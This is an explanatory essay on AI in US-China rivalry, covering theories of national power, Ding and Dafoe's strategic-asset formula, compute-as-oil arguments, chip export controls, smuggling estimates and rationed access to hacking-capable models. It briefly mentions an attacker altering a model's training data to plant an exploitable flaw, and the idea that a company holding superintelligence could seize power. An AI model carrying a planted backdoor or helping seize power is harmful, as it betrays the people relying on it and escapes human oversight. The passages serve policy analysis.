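# AI in Great-Power Competition: Strategic Resource, General-Purpose Technology or Something New in Kind

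## Power, advantage and the three claims about AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of computer techniques for tasks that people otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Great-power competition is the rivalry of the strongest states, today chiefly the United States and China, for security, wealth and influence. Most writers on the subject agree that AI matters to this rivalry, but they disagree about what kind of advantage it gives. Some treat AI as a scarce resource that a state should secure for itself and keep from its rivals. Others treat it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and expect the rewards to go to whichever country uses it most widely and effectively. Still others think that AI differs in kind from earlier technology and could change how states gain and keep power.

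This dispute is partly about AI itself, but it also arises because people mean different things by "power", "gain" and "lead", words that are much older than the technology.

### Resources and outcomes

National power is a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants against resistance. Nye similarly defines power in *The Future of Power* (2011) as "the ability to affect others to produce the outcomes one wants". That ability is hard to see until a state tries to use it, so analysts usually count resources instead, such as population, economic output or warships.

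Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, define national power as all the resources and capabilities a nation can draw on to pursue its goals, and propose four numbers to measure the part that comes from AI. One is the country's total computing capacity in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a thousand billion billion calculations a second). The other three count the advanced AI models available to it from the newest generation, from the last three generations, and from all generations. They call the measure notional, and it doesn't capture how countries use their machines, which could differ greatly between two countries with equal scores. Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), counts more carefully by subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets. This reveals weaknesses in China that gross output and population don't show, but the result is still a count of what a state holds.

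Such counts often predict badly. Baldwin wrote *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) a few years after the United States, by most counts the strongest country in the world, had failed to get its way in Vietnam. He considered two explanations for such failures. One is that the state had the right resources but lacked the skill or the will to use them. The other, which he thought analysts neglected, is that they had counted resources suited to some other contest. In his words, the state "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear bombers may deter a nuclear attack but be useless for persuading the population of a distant country. Baldwin therefore insisted that a statement about power specify who is trying to get whom to do what. He pointed out that oil and uranium were not power resources before the nineteenth century, because nobody had a use for them.

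Both explanations also apply to AI. A state with the best code-writing model may get better at breaking into foreign networks without getting better at holding an alliance together. Any result also depends on conversion, the steps by which a technical capability becomes wealth, military strength or influence.

### Gains and leads

A state makes an absolute gain when it has more than before, and a relative gain when its position improves compared with a rival's. If AI added 5% to American output and 8% to Chinese output, the United States would gain absolutely but lose relative to China. Realists, who stress that states must look after their own security, expect governments to care a great deal about relative gains. An Open University course page quotes two realists, Joseph Grieco and Kenneth Waltz, as saying that a state may refuse even a large gain if it fears what the other side will do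 with its own. Ordinary citizens sometimes reason similarly. In a 1991 survey reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Americans Favor Curbs on Japanese Imports, Poll Finds*, a majority of Americans wanted restrictions on Japanese goods even if prices rose. That fits a worry about relative gains, though the respondents may have had American jobs in mind.

Governments do not apply the logic uniformly, even in war. According to *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies*, an article in *International Security*, Britain kept trading with its enemies until October 1918, about six weeks before the Armistice. At the start of the war it restricted only 20% of the goods that it eventually banned. The article's explanation is that Britain allowed trade in products that the enemy would need longer to turn into military strength than the war was expected to last, and banned more as the expected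 length of the war grew. The same reasoning applies to AI exports, because a chip that helps a rival's factories in ten years poses a different problem from one that helps its hackers next month.

How much relative gains matter also depends on the number of rivals. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to tie a state's concern with relative gains to the constraints it faces, whereas earlier writers had assumed a fixed preference. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less with more than two. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, expected concern with relative gains to do little harm after the Cold War, partly because he expected a world of several powers with shifting alliances.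 AI at present looks more like the bipolar contest Segal describes in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026): as of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips, and China about 15%. If his description is right, AI is close to the two-state case, in which relative gains matter most.

Finally, a lead may be temporary or durable. In 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every other afloat, but by 1909 Germany had ships of the same type in service. Britain's industrial lead, by contrast, supported its position for much of the nineteenth century. A durable lead survives rivals' serious efforts to match it, but it can still end if the thing in which a state leads stops mattering. Nye lists a different source of advantage for each century: colonies and gold bullion for sixteenth-century Spain, trade and finance for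 the Dutch in the seventeenth, and a large population for eighteenth-century France. Anyone who forecasts that AI will give a lasting advantage is therefore predicting both that rivals will fail to catch up and that the advantage will remain worth having.

### The vocabulary of AI

Researchers have developed AI techniques since the mid-twentieth century, and these techniques differ a good deal. The political scientist Erica Lonergan makes this point in Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek's *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?* (2026), a roundtable on AI and state power, and distrusts sweeping predictions because of it. Most of the argument about national power concerns one branch of AI, the large models that learn patterns from enormous amounts of data and can then write, program, answer questions or carry out long tasks.

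A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run models. A country short of compute therefore struggles to build new models and cannot let many people use existing ones. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its learned parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Sarah Godek, who studies China at the Stimson Center, a think tank, notes that China's open models give other countries access to strong algorithms, provided they have the compute.

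Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Writers differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify, so a forecast of AGI means little without its author's definition. Segal defines superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields. Many leaders of the companies that build frontier models believe that models will keep improving at predictable rates as developers add computing power and data. Segal writes that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if they are right, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

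### The three claims

According to the strategic resource claim, AI or something it depends on is scarce, and a state gains power by securing it or denying it to others. Godek argues that most countries cannot afford their own data centres, which need costly chips, electricity and water, and will have to rely on American and Chinese ones. Both suppliers gain leverage because a quarrel with either could cut a country off. She cites the American ban on exports of the most advanced chips to China, which created bottlenecks for Chinese models. She also reports smuggling, and Chinese models reportedly trained on banned chips, so the denial was far from complete. A stricter version of the claim covers only strategic assets, which are goods important to national rivalry that firms and armed services, left alone, will under-supply or fail to protect.

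The general-purpose technology claim is that AI can improve work in most sectors, but only where people change what they do to take advantage of it, so the gains depend on diffusion, the spread of the technology among users. Lonergan quotes Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, who calls AI an enabler and compares it with the internal combustion engine and electricity. She adds that, according to research on military innovation, what an armed force gains from a new technology depends partly on its organisation and culture. Segal finds the same idea among the middle powers, including the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, which hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it.

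The new-in-kind claim is that AI would change the process by which states gain, keep and lose power. If power merely passes to the states that do best with the newest important technology, then AI is this century's version of bullion or steam, and it joins Nye's list without being new in kind. People who make the new-in-kind claim have at least three different changes in mind.

One possibility is that AI might shorten the path from a discovery to a weapon or a product, so that small leads count for more than they used to. Segal describes another, in which the gap between leaders and followers widens until middle powers can never close it. This could happen if model development continues to need enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI systems can be used to improve AI systems. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough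 to allow complete world domination.

The remaining change concerns who holds power. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal thinks that a company with superintelligence could seize power for itself. The evidence so far that power is moving to companies is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government restricted the use of its products in defence contracts and told federal agencies to phase them out. Stephen Weymouth, a political economist, takes the episode as a sign that a few firms now shape the limits of military power, but it is also a sign that a state can still punish a firm that refuses its demands.

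The resource claim and the general-purpose technology claim are compatible. A technology can depend on a scarce input while its benefits still depend on how well people use it. Compute links the two claims. A hospital needs chips to use a model, just as a laboratory does, so a government that denies chips to a rival also slows the spread of AI there. Supporters of each claim disagree mainly about whether a shortage of chips or a shortage of organisations ready to use them limits AI first.

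The new-in-kind claim conflicts with the other two only on some readings. If it means faster conversion, it is compatible with both. If it means that followers can no longer catch up, the general-purpose technology claim becomes hard to defend, because it relies on followers having years to copy the technology and put it to work. The resource claim would hold for a while, because compute would help determine who pulls ahead, but afterwards control of chips would no longer be one bargaining lever among many. If it means that power moves from governments to companies, both claims are wrong to assume that states secure the resource and spread the technology.

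### One state, three advisers

Suppose one state's companies build the best AI models, but its hospitals, factories and ministries are slow to adopt them. A rival state's models are a year behind, but it uses them everywhere. The first state's government has one large new batch of chips to allocate, and it asks three advisers what to do.

The adviser who sees AI as a strategic resource would keep the chips at home, tighten controls on selling similar ones to the rival, and protect the laboratories against theft. She regrets the slow adoption at home, but she would start with the inputs that the rival's wide use of AI depends on, because her own government may be able to cut them off.

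The adviser who sees AI as a general-purpose technology thinks slow adoption is the main problem. He would rent the chips cheaply to hospitals and small manufacturers, pay for training, and rewrite the purchasing rules that keep ministries from buying software. He cares less about the one-year lead in models, because the rival can copy a model sooner than his own country can learn new ways of working. He would also dislike some of the export controls, because foreign customers who fear losing access will buy elsewhere. Segal has a related worry that if Washington oversteps in its dealings with its own companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology.

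The adviser who expects AI systems to speed up AI research would give the chips to the laboratories, to develop the next model and work on keeping it secure and under control. She values adoption mainly because sales pay for research. A colleague who agrees that AI is new in kind but worries more about corporate power might want the government to own the chips.

All of them may accept the same facts about the two countries. They cannot all have the same chips.

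### Four questions

To choose between the advisers, a government needs to know where their claims could fail. The table gives the answers each claim implies to four questions: what is scarce, what converts it into power, how fast rivals catch up, and what would show the claim false. For the new-in-kind claim, the table uses the version in which followers cannot catch up.

| | Strategic resource | General-purpose technology | New in kind |
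|---|---|---|---|
| What is scarce? | Chips, data centres, energy and skilled researchers; perhaps the best models | Organisations and workers able to put AI to good use | Time, and the compute needed to reach self-improving AI first |
| What converts it into power? | Control of access: the state uses the input and can withhold it | Adoption across firms, public services and armed forces | Feedback, as AI systems speed up the making of better ones |
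| How fast do rivals catch up? | As fast as they can build, buy, smuggle or replace the input | Quickly in models, slowly in adoption | More and more slowly, and past some point not at all |
| What would show the claim false? | States without the input field comparable AI at a bearable cost | Over many years, slow adopters with the best models outgrow and outfight wide adopters | AI does most AI research and the followers still close the gap |

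The evidence for the last row will arrive at different times. Export controls already test the resource claim by showing what Chinese developers can build without the best chips. Testing the general-purpose technology claim will take years of data on adoption and growth. The new-in-kind claim is hard to test in time, because once a lead had plainly become permanent, it would be too late for other states to respond. A government deciding whether to act on that claim has to judge it earlier, by how much AI is already speeding up AI research and whether the gap between the leading developers and the rest is growing.

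## AI as a strategic asset

*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) offers a test for which goods and technologies need attention from the highest levels of a state, and which the state can safely leave to companies and the separate branches of its armed forces. This test is stricter than the common use of "strategic" to mean very important, which doesn't help a government decide whether to guard its chips, its models or its engineers.

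Their answer rests on externalities, which are effects that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that buys a part from the cheapest foreign supplier counts the money it saves but not the harm to the rest of the country if a hostile government later stops the supply. Armed services have a similar problem, since a navy will spend its budget on what helps the navy.

### The formula

Ding and Dafoe express the test as a multiplication:

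Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. Freight transport scores higher than high fashion because it adds more to a country's growth.

Externality is the extent to which companies and individual armed services, acting on their own, will give the asset less attention than is best for the nation. Research into basic technologies has high externality because a company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit and so spends too little.

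Nationalization here means the degree to which an external effect falls more on one nation than on its rivals, not public ownership. Basic medical research brings large benefits to people who never paid for it, but those benefits spread across the world and leave no country ahead. A government may still have good reason to fund it for the absolute gain.

The factors multiply, so a score near zero on any of them brings the total near zero. Infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but Ding and Dafoe don't count it as strategic because most countries can easily build or buy one. Wheat isn't strategic for a similar reason. A brewing technique that rewards long experience would have an externality, but brewing is too small an industry to affect national power. ITER, the fusion experiment that 35 nations run together, is important, and starting a competing project would be enormously expensive,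 but its results will spread among many countries. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because states already take full charge of them and don't rely on companies that might neglect them.

The formula measures how much a government has to do beyond what companies and armed services already do, so a vital good can score low. Ding and Dafoe give no units for the three factors, so nobody can calculate a numerical score. In practice the formula works as a checklist, and a good must meet all three criteria to count as strategic.

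### Three reasons for neglect

Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics", or common ways in which companies and armed services come to neglect something the nation needs.

The cumulative logic applies where experience, scale or an early start keeps newcomers out. Ding and Dafoe's main example is aircraft engines. Research is expensive and the learning curve is steep, so a new maker faces years of losses that few private investors will accept. Chinese defence firms had state support but still lagged behind the top producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote. With stealth fighters, much of the necessary knowledge lies in the collective memory of large organisations, so a rival can't get it by stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers. Such advantages often fade as a technology matures, as they did in steelmaking once it became standard and newcomers learned it.

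The infrastructure logic applies when an asset brings benefits across the whole economy or military, but its builder can charge for only a fraction of those benefits. Between 1850 and 1890, American railroads let workers move to better jobs, factories produce for larger markets and wholesalers send food over long distances. The railroad companies collected fares and freight charges, but much of the gain went to others.

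Radar is a military example. Germany had the more advanced sets early on, but its navy, which began work on radar in the early 1930s, shared none of it with the air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but no fighters went up to meet it. The British had built their radar into an air defence system, with standard reports of the number, course and heading of enemy aircraft.

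The dependency logic applies where a country needs steady supplies of something that has few sellers and no good substitute. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, but the British blockade cut it off from Chile, which produced almost 80% of the world's supply. Ding and Dafoe note that Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists had not had a way to make synthetic nitrogen. A country that is cut off is therefore under pressure to find a substitute, and sometimes it succeeds.

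This kind of dependency applies to things a state must keep buying, such as imported fuel. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, remain useful without new deliveries every month.

Oil meets all three conditions. A few large companies came to dominate the world industry, which fits the cumulative logic. Oil improved transport, factories and armed forces together, and no single company or military service had a full incentive to bring about all of these improvements. Modern economies burn so much oil that they struggle to store enough, so a supplier can do damage quickly by cutting them off. Japan relied on the United States for 80% of its oil before the Second World War, and the American embargo of 1941 had devastating effects on its forces.

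The logics can also conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the Royal Navy from coal to oil, he could expect faster ships with a longer range across the fleet. But Britain had plenty of its own coal and would have to import oil from distant countries, so the conversion would create a new dependency.

### American lists and Japanese rivals

In the late 1980s Japan was overtaking the United States in several advanced industries. Alarmed, American officials, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe used this episode to test their framework. They reasoned that if the framework was useful, the Americans would have mistakenly called some assets strategic that lacked one of the factors, and missed others that had all of them.

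They found an example of the first kind in machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape parts. In 1986 Washington designated the whole industry as strategic, mainly on national security grounds, and negotiated five-year limits on exports to the United States from Japan and other countries. But many machine tools were mature, standard models that no single country dominated. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan for some types. The real dependence was limited to a much narrower set of products, such as grinders for ceramics, where Japan dominated American imports.

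The label "high-tech" caused similar confusion. The Department of Commerce reported a high-tech trade deficit in 1986, and its statistics counted scales and cash registers because they were classed as office and computing machines. For 1985 to 1988, counting by product instead of by industry changed a deficit of $17 billion to a surplus of $3.5 billion.

An example of the opposite mistake emerged in November 1988, when the American company Avtex announced that foreign competition was forcing it to close. Avtex was the only producer of a rayon fibre used in missiles and rockets. Other fibres could have replaced it, but the military's stocks would have run out before it could certify them. Government and aerospace officials negotiated a deal to keep the company open. The Pentagon's lists ranked technologies by how much they contributed to the superiority of American weapons, a measure that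 gave no reason to include rayon.

Software was a less obvious oversight, because the Pentagon included it on its list of the most essential technologies. Officials saw that software was important but paid too little attention to the benefits of sharing it. Weapons programmes used about 400 programming languages and variants. The Pentagon tried to impose a standard language, Ada, but the responsible office's budget peaked at $7 million, and the Air Force sent nobody to a conference on the subject. Ada also moved the military further from commercial software, which was improving much faster.

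These cases show that the framework can classify past mistakes, but not that a government using it would have done better. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge this. Many other things affect a country's wealth and strength, and Japan's later economic troubles weakened its machine tool industry anyway. They also admit that unjustified uses of the word "strategic" are easy to find, because interest groups like the word. Overlooked assets are the harder test, and Ding and Dafoe offer only two main examples, both chosen with hindsight. They also warn that correctly identifying a strategic asset doesn't guarantee good policy, since wasteful government intervention can cost more than the neglect it was meant to correct.

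### Scoring the parts of AI

"AI" is as broad a category as "machine tools", so it makes more sense to score its parts. Ding and Dafoe did this in some detail only for chips, where they saw all three logics. The table applies their factors to five other parts. The entries are rough judgements for the United States in its rivalry with China, and a reader who weighs the factors differently could change several of them.

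| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips | High: developers need them to train models and to run them | High: cumulative, infrastructure and dependency logics all apply | High: a few firms, in the United States and places friendly to it, design and make them | High |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | High, because of the chips | High: dependency on a single maker for the most advanced type, and steep cumulative barriers | High while rivals can't build their own | High |
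| Weights (learned parameters) of an unpublished frontier model | High, until newer models replace it | High: theft would cost the nation more than the developer, who may therefore spend too little on security | High while secret, close to zero after publication | High, but for a short time |
| Data | Varies greatly | Low for public text; higher for military or medical records that offices don't share | Low for public text; high for records a state can keep to itself | Mostly low, with exceptions |
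| Researchers | High | Medium: they take what they learn to the next employer | Medium: they can emigrate | Medium to high |
| Deployed applications | High in total, small one by one | High: one user's lessons help others (infrastructure logic) | Medium: software sells abroad, while new skills and routines mostly stay at home | Medium to high |

The theft of model weights doesn't fit any of the three logics well. Ding and Dafoe expected such gaps and sketched a further logic, the "poisoned chalice", in which an adversary tampers with something early in a supply chain. An attacker could, for example, alter a model's training data to plant a flaw and exploit it later. According to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. A country that receives researchers trained elsewhere benefits from education that another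 country paid for.

Ding and Dafoe judged the infrastructure logic the most central for AI. They agreed with leading economists that AI is a general-purpose technology, whose benefits spread so widely and arrive so slowly that private investors can capture only a small part of them. They cited Vernon Ruttan, who studied six such technologies and found that large, long-term government investment had been necessary to speed up their commercial development. They also expected the Pentagon's past problems with software to recur with AI, because AI systems are software and military AI projects were cut off from civilian practice.

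The dependency logic had nevertheless received disproportionate attention. Ding and Dafoe suspected this was partly because scholars of economic statecraft mostly study sanctions and trade restrictions. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, offer another explanation: officials can count chips, license their export and inspect the data centres that hold them, but they can't easily measure what someone intends to do with an AI system. The same reasoning would apply to adoption. A government can stop a shipment of chips this month, while the benefits of teaching small manufacturers to use AI may take years to appear in statistics.

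Ding and Dafoe published their ranking before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, and before spending on compute reached its present scale. Both developments strengthen the dependency logic. The problem Ding and Dafoe had in mind remains, because a country with plenty of chips may still lack the skills to use them in its ministries and factories.

### Compute and oil

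The best-known argument for treating AI as a dependency problem compares compute with oil. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that both are scarce, concentrated, controllable, and highly useful to the economy and the military. Russell and McGravey (2025) also compare the two in *Digital oil*, but they are less interested than IAPS in what a government can withhold. They prefer the oil comparison to the more common one with nuclear technology, partly because private companies develop chips and AI and people use them in so many ways. The comparison leads them to recommend rules for a stable domestic market and international bodies to oversee the trade in raw materials for chips.

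AI chips resemble oil in that a few producers dominate supply, and IAPS argues that the production of cutting-edge AI chips is even more concentrated than oil production. It estimates that the American company Nvidia has 80–95% of the AI chip market. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. Demand also far exceeds supply, and Nvidia's flagship chip cost three times as much as its equivalent five years earlier, after inflation.

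Because so much chip production happens in Taiwan, the United States is exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as well as its rivals. In a report listed on its *Geopolitics of AI* page, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to these shocks as the United States.

Chips are less like oil after delivery. A navy must replace the fuel its ships burn, but a data centre that can get no new chips can keep using the ones it has. In Ding and Dafoe's terms, chips fall somewhere between oil and stealth aircraft, which a state can keep flying without monthly deliveries.

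Oil keeps for years, so a state can build up a useful reserve against an embargo. But chips lose their value quickly as better ones arrive. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest generation, delivers 5.4 times the performance of the previous one for the same electricity. A stockpile of old chips is therefore a poor defence against a rival who keeps buying new ones.

An embargo on chips therefore works differently from an embargo on oil. Without oil, Japan's ships and aircraft would eventually have stopped, whereas a country without new chips keeps the computing capacity it has but falls behind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. If a country held 10% of the total and couldn't add to it while the rest of the world kept up that pace, its share would fall to about 3% after one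 year and about 1% after two, even if all its chips still worked. Falling behind in this way matters more for a country racing to build frontier models than for one running a hospital booking system.

The biggest difference between fuel and compute is that fuel is used up in moving a ship, while compute spent on training produces a model that can be copied at almost no cost. When a developer releases the model's weights openly, countries that could never have afforded to train it get it for free. They still need compute to run it for millions of people, so copying reduces their dependence on compute but does not end it.

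A related objection concerns efficiency. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4, released the year before, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that American controls were making Chinese companies use computing power very efficiently, and that this skill would help them even more once China could make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that developers who find a more efficient method also use it to train larger models and serve more people, so they want as many chips as before. It adds that if scarcity were an advantage, countries would be taxing chip imports and companies would be selling off their chips.

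The reply is convincing for companies at the frontier. It is weaker for a state that only wants the capabilities of last year's best models, because each gain in efficiency makes those capabilities less expensive to obtain.

Gupta and Reddie question whether compute is the right thing to watch. Ukraine's military uses small models on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. A model trained on *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, identifies radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither application needs anything near a frontier data centre. These examples are good evidence that a state can't keep AI out of a rival's weapons by denying it the largest chips. They offer little evidence about research or economic growth, for which large amounts of compute may matter much more.

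### Who holds the compute

Estimates agree that the United States has far more compute than any other country, but they differ considerably on China's share depending on what they count. The shares that Segal quoted for May 2025 come from Epoch AI, which added up the performance of AI chip clusters by location. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate, based on customs records, of where chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI also tracks who owns the chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the ownership data to measure China's share in electrical power instead of computing power.

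| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of AI clusters, by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| AI compute by country of arrival, since 2022 | 72% | About 10%, including Chinese-made chips |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
| Electrical power, from the ownership data | No figure | About 11% |

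China's share is larger when measured by electrical power, probably because its chips need more electricity for the same calculation. The ownership figure is low partly because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these make up about 3% of the world's stock, and including them would bring China's share to roughly 8%.

Ownership data also miss the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. When a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, a tally by location counts them towards Malaysia and a tally by owner counts them towards the operator. The table therefore doesn't show how much compute Chinese developers can use.

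The same imbalance exists between individual data centres. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that began shipping in 2022. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What export controls have achieved

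The United States first restricted sales of chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, including Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 it extended the controls to advanced chips in general and tightened them a year later. The controls have most clearly affected China's ability to make its own chips.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million, or less than 4%. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. In 2025 its leading chip still used memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and processors made by TSMC, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei will use up this foreign stock in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay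 around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. American restrictions on lithography machines are a longer-lasting limit, because Huawei's Chinese manufacturer can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can.

These forecasts depend on how fast Chinese memory makers expand. No one knows how far behind Huawei would be without the controls, since Nvidia and TSMC had a long head start. But Epoch AI attributes the lithography limit directly to American policy, and that limit explains much of the gap in the chips' performance.

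Smuggling has undone part of the effect of export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because the estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling investigators detect. Trade records are consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

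US policy on chip exports has also changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Department of Commerce issued a worldwide system of quotas and tiers for advanced chips, and within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw the system. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government took a 25% tariff. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

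The Chinese government then delayed the imports, which few supporters or opponents of the sales had planned for. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, although Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. IAPS had pointed to the absence of import barriers as proof that no country thinks itself better off with less compute. Beijing's barrier doesn't quite refute that, because it is meant to make Chinese companies buy Chinese processors. But the government is accepting a shortage in the hope of ending its dependence on foreign chips.

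Ding and Dafoe had foreseen some of this. They pointed out that American firms held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and that controls would shift some of their sales to European and Japanese competitors. Exploiting a rival's dependence can thus weaken the lead that created it. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of new AI computing power after official Nvidia exports paused. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, made much the same argument against the controls.

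The cost to American companies looks small for now. On November 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce issued a rule against supplying advanced chips to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The bank Jefferies thought the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Nvidia replied that it had enough unfilled orders to make up the difference. As long as chips are this scarce, other customers will buy the ones China cannot. If demand fell, the lost sales would start to hurt, and the trade-off that Ding and Dafoe described would return.

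Leading Chinese laboratories had been using banned Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Under the new rule, large foreign data centres that want such chips must certify that they don't serve Chinese customers. The president of the Chinese company Tencent said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. One day after the rule appeared, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that these chips were two generations behind Nvidia's best.

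By late 2026, the controls had helped keep China's share of the world's compute low, and other buyers were making up for the sales American companies lost. The controls had not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models. Gupta and Reddie cite Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 as models trained on chips that complied with the rules. Other models may have relied more on smuggled or rented chips. Researchers recently found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. Heavier reliance on banned chips would make these models weaker evidence that developers can do without such chips and stronger evidence that the controls are leaky.

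### Rationed access to models

Copying a model costs almost nothing, so models, unlike chips, are scarce only because developers keep the weights private, run the models on their own or rented machines and decide who may use them. Segal warns that companies in a dispute over taxes or content moderation could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models.

Developers have the best reason to restrict access to a model when it is good at hacking. A thief could use it to find the same flaws in a bank's software that the bank could. A developer may therefore offer the full capability only to customers it has vetted and give everyone else a version that refuses hacking requests.

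Under Ding and Dafoe's formula, an AI model with cyber capabilities scores high on importance if it is good enough to protect or disrupt essential networks. Its externality is also large, because the developer pays for little of the damage when criminals misuse the model and earns little when a country's networks become safer. The nationalization score depends on who gets access. If a developer gives companies in its own country access first, their networks become safer while foreign ones, including those of allies, stay exposed.

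An ally without access to a restricted AI model depends on a foreign company's list of approved customers. It can ask the company for a place on the list, have its government bargain for one, or pay for domestic models and chips, which is part of what governments mean by AI sovereignty. Building a comparable model takes a lot of compute, and the restriction may end before the model is ready, because it stops working once somebody steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model. The ally has to judge how long that will take, and its attackers may get the model first.

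## General-purpose technologies and the rise of great powers

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who devised the strategic-asset formula with Dafoe, argues that governments worry too much about having the best technology first. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies past industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that came out ahead were those that spread a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, regardless of who invented it. An ally that bargains for a place on a foreign company's customer list assumes instead that its security and prosperity depend on getting the best AI model soon.

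### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual definition in a 1995 article. Such a technology is useful in most sectors, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts complementary innovations, meaning new products and ways of working in the sectors that use it. These innovations are important for growth because they create a feedback loop. Better electric motors led toolmakers to design new machines, the new machines increased demand for motors, and the added sales funded further improvements.

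Electricity clearly meets all three criteria. Homes, factories, hospitals and farms use it, generators and grids improved for decades, and it made the telephone, the radio and the computer possible.

Nuclear power is important, but it is not a general-purpose technology, even if electricity is. Reactors generate electricity and drive some submarines and ships, but they do little else. A factory uses the same machines whether its power comes from a nuclear plant or a coal plant, so nuclear power leaves other inventors little to add.

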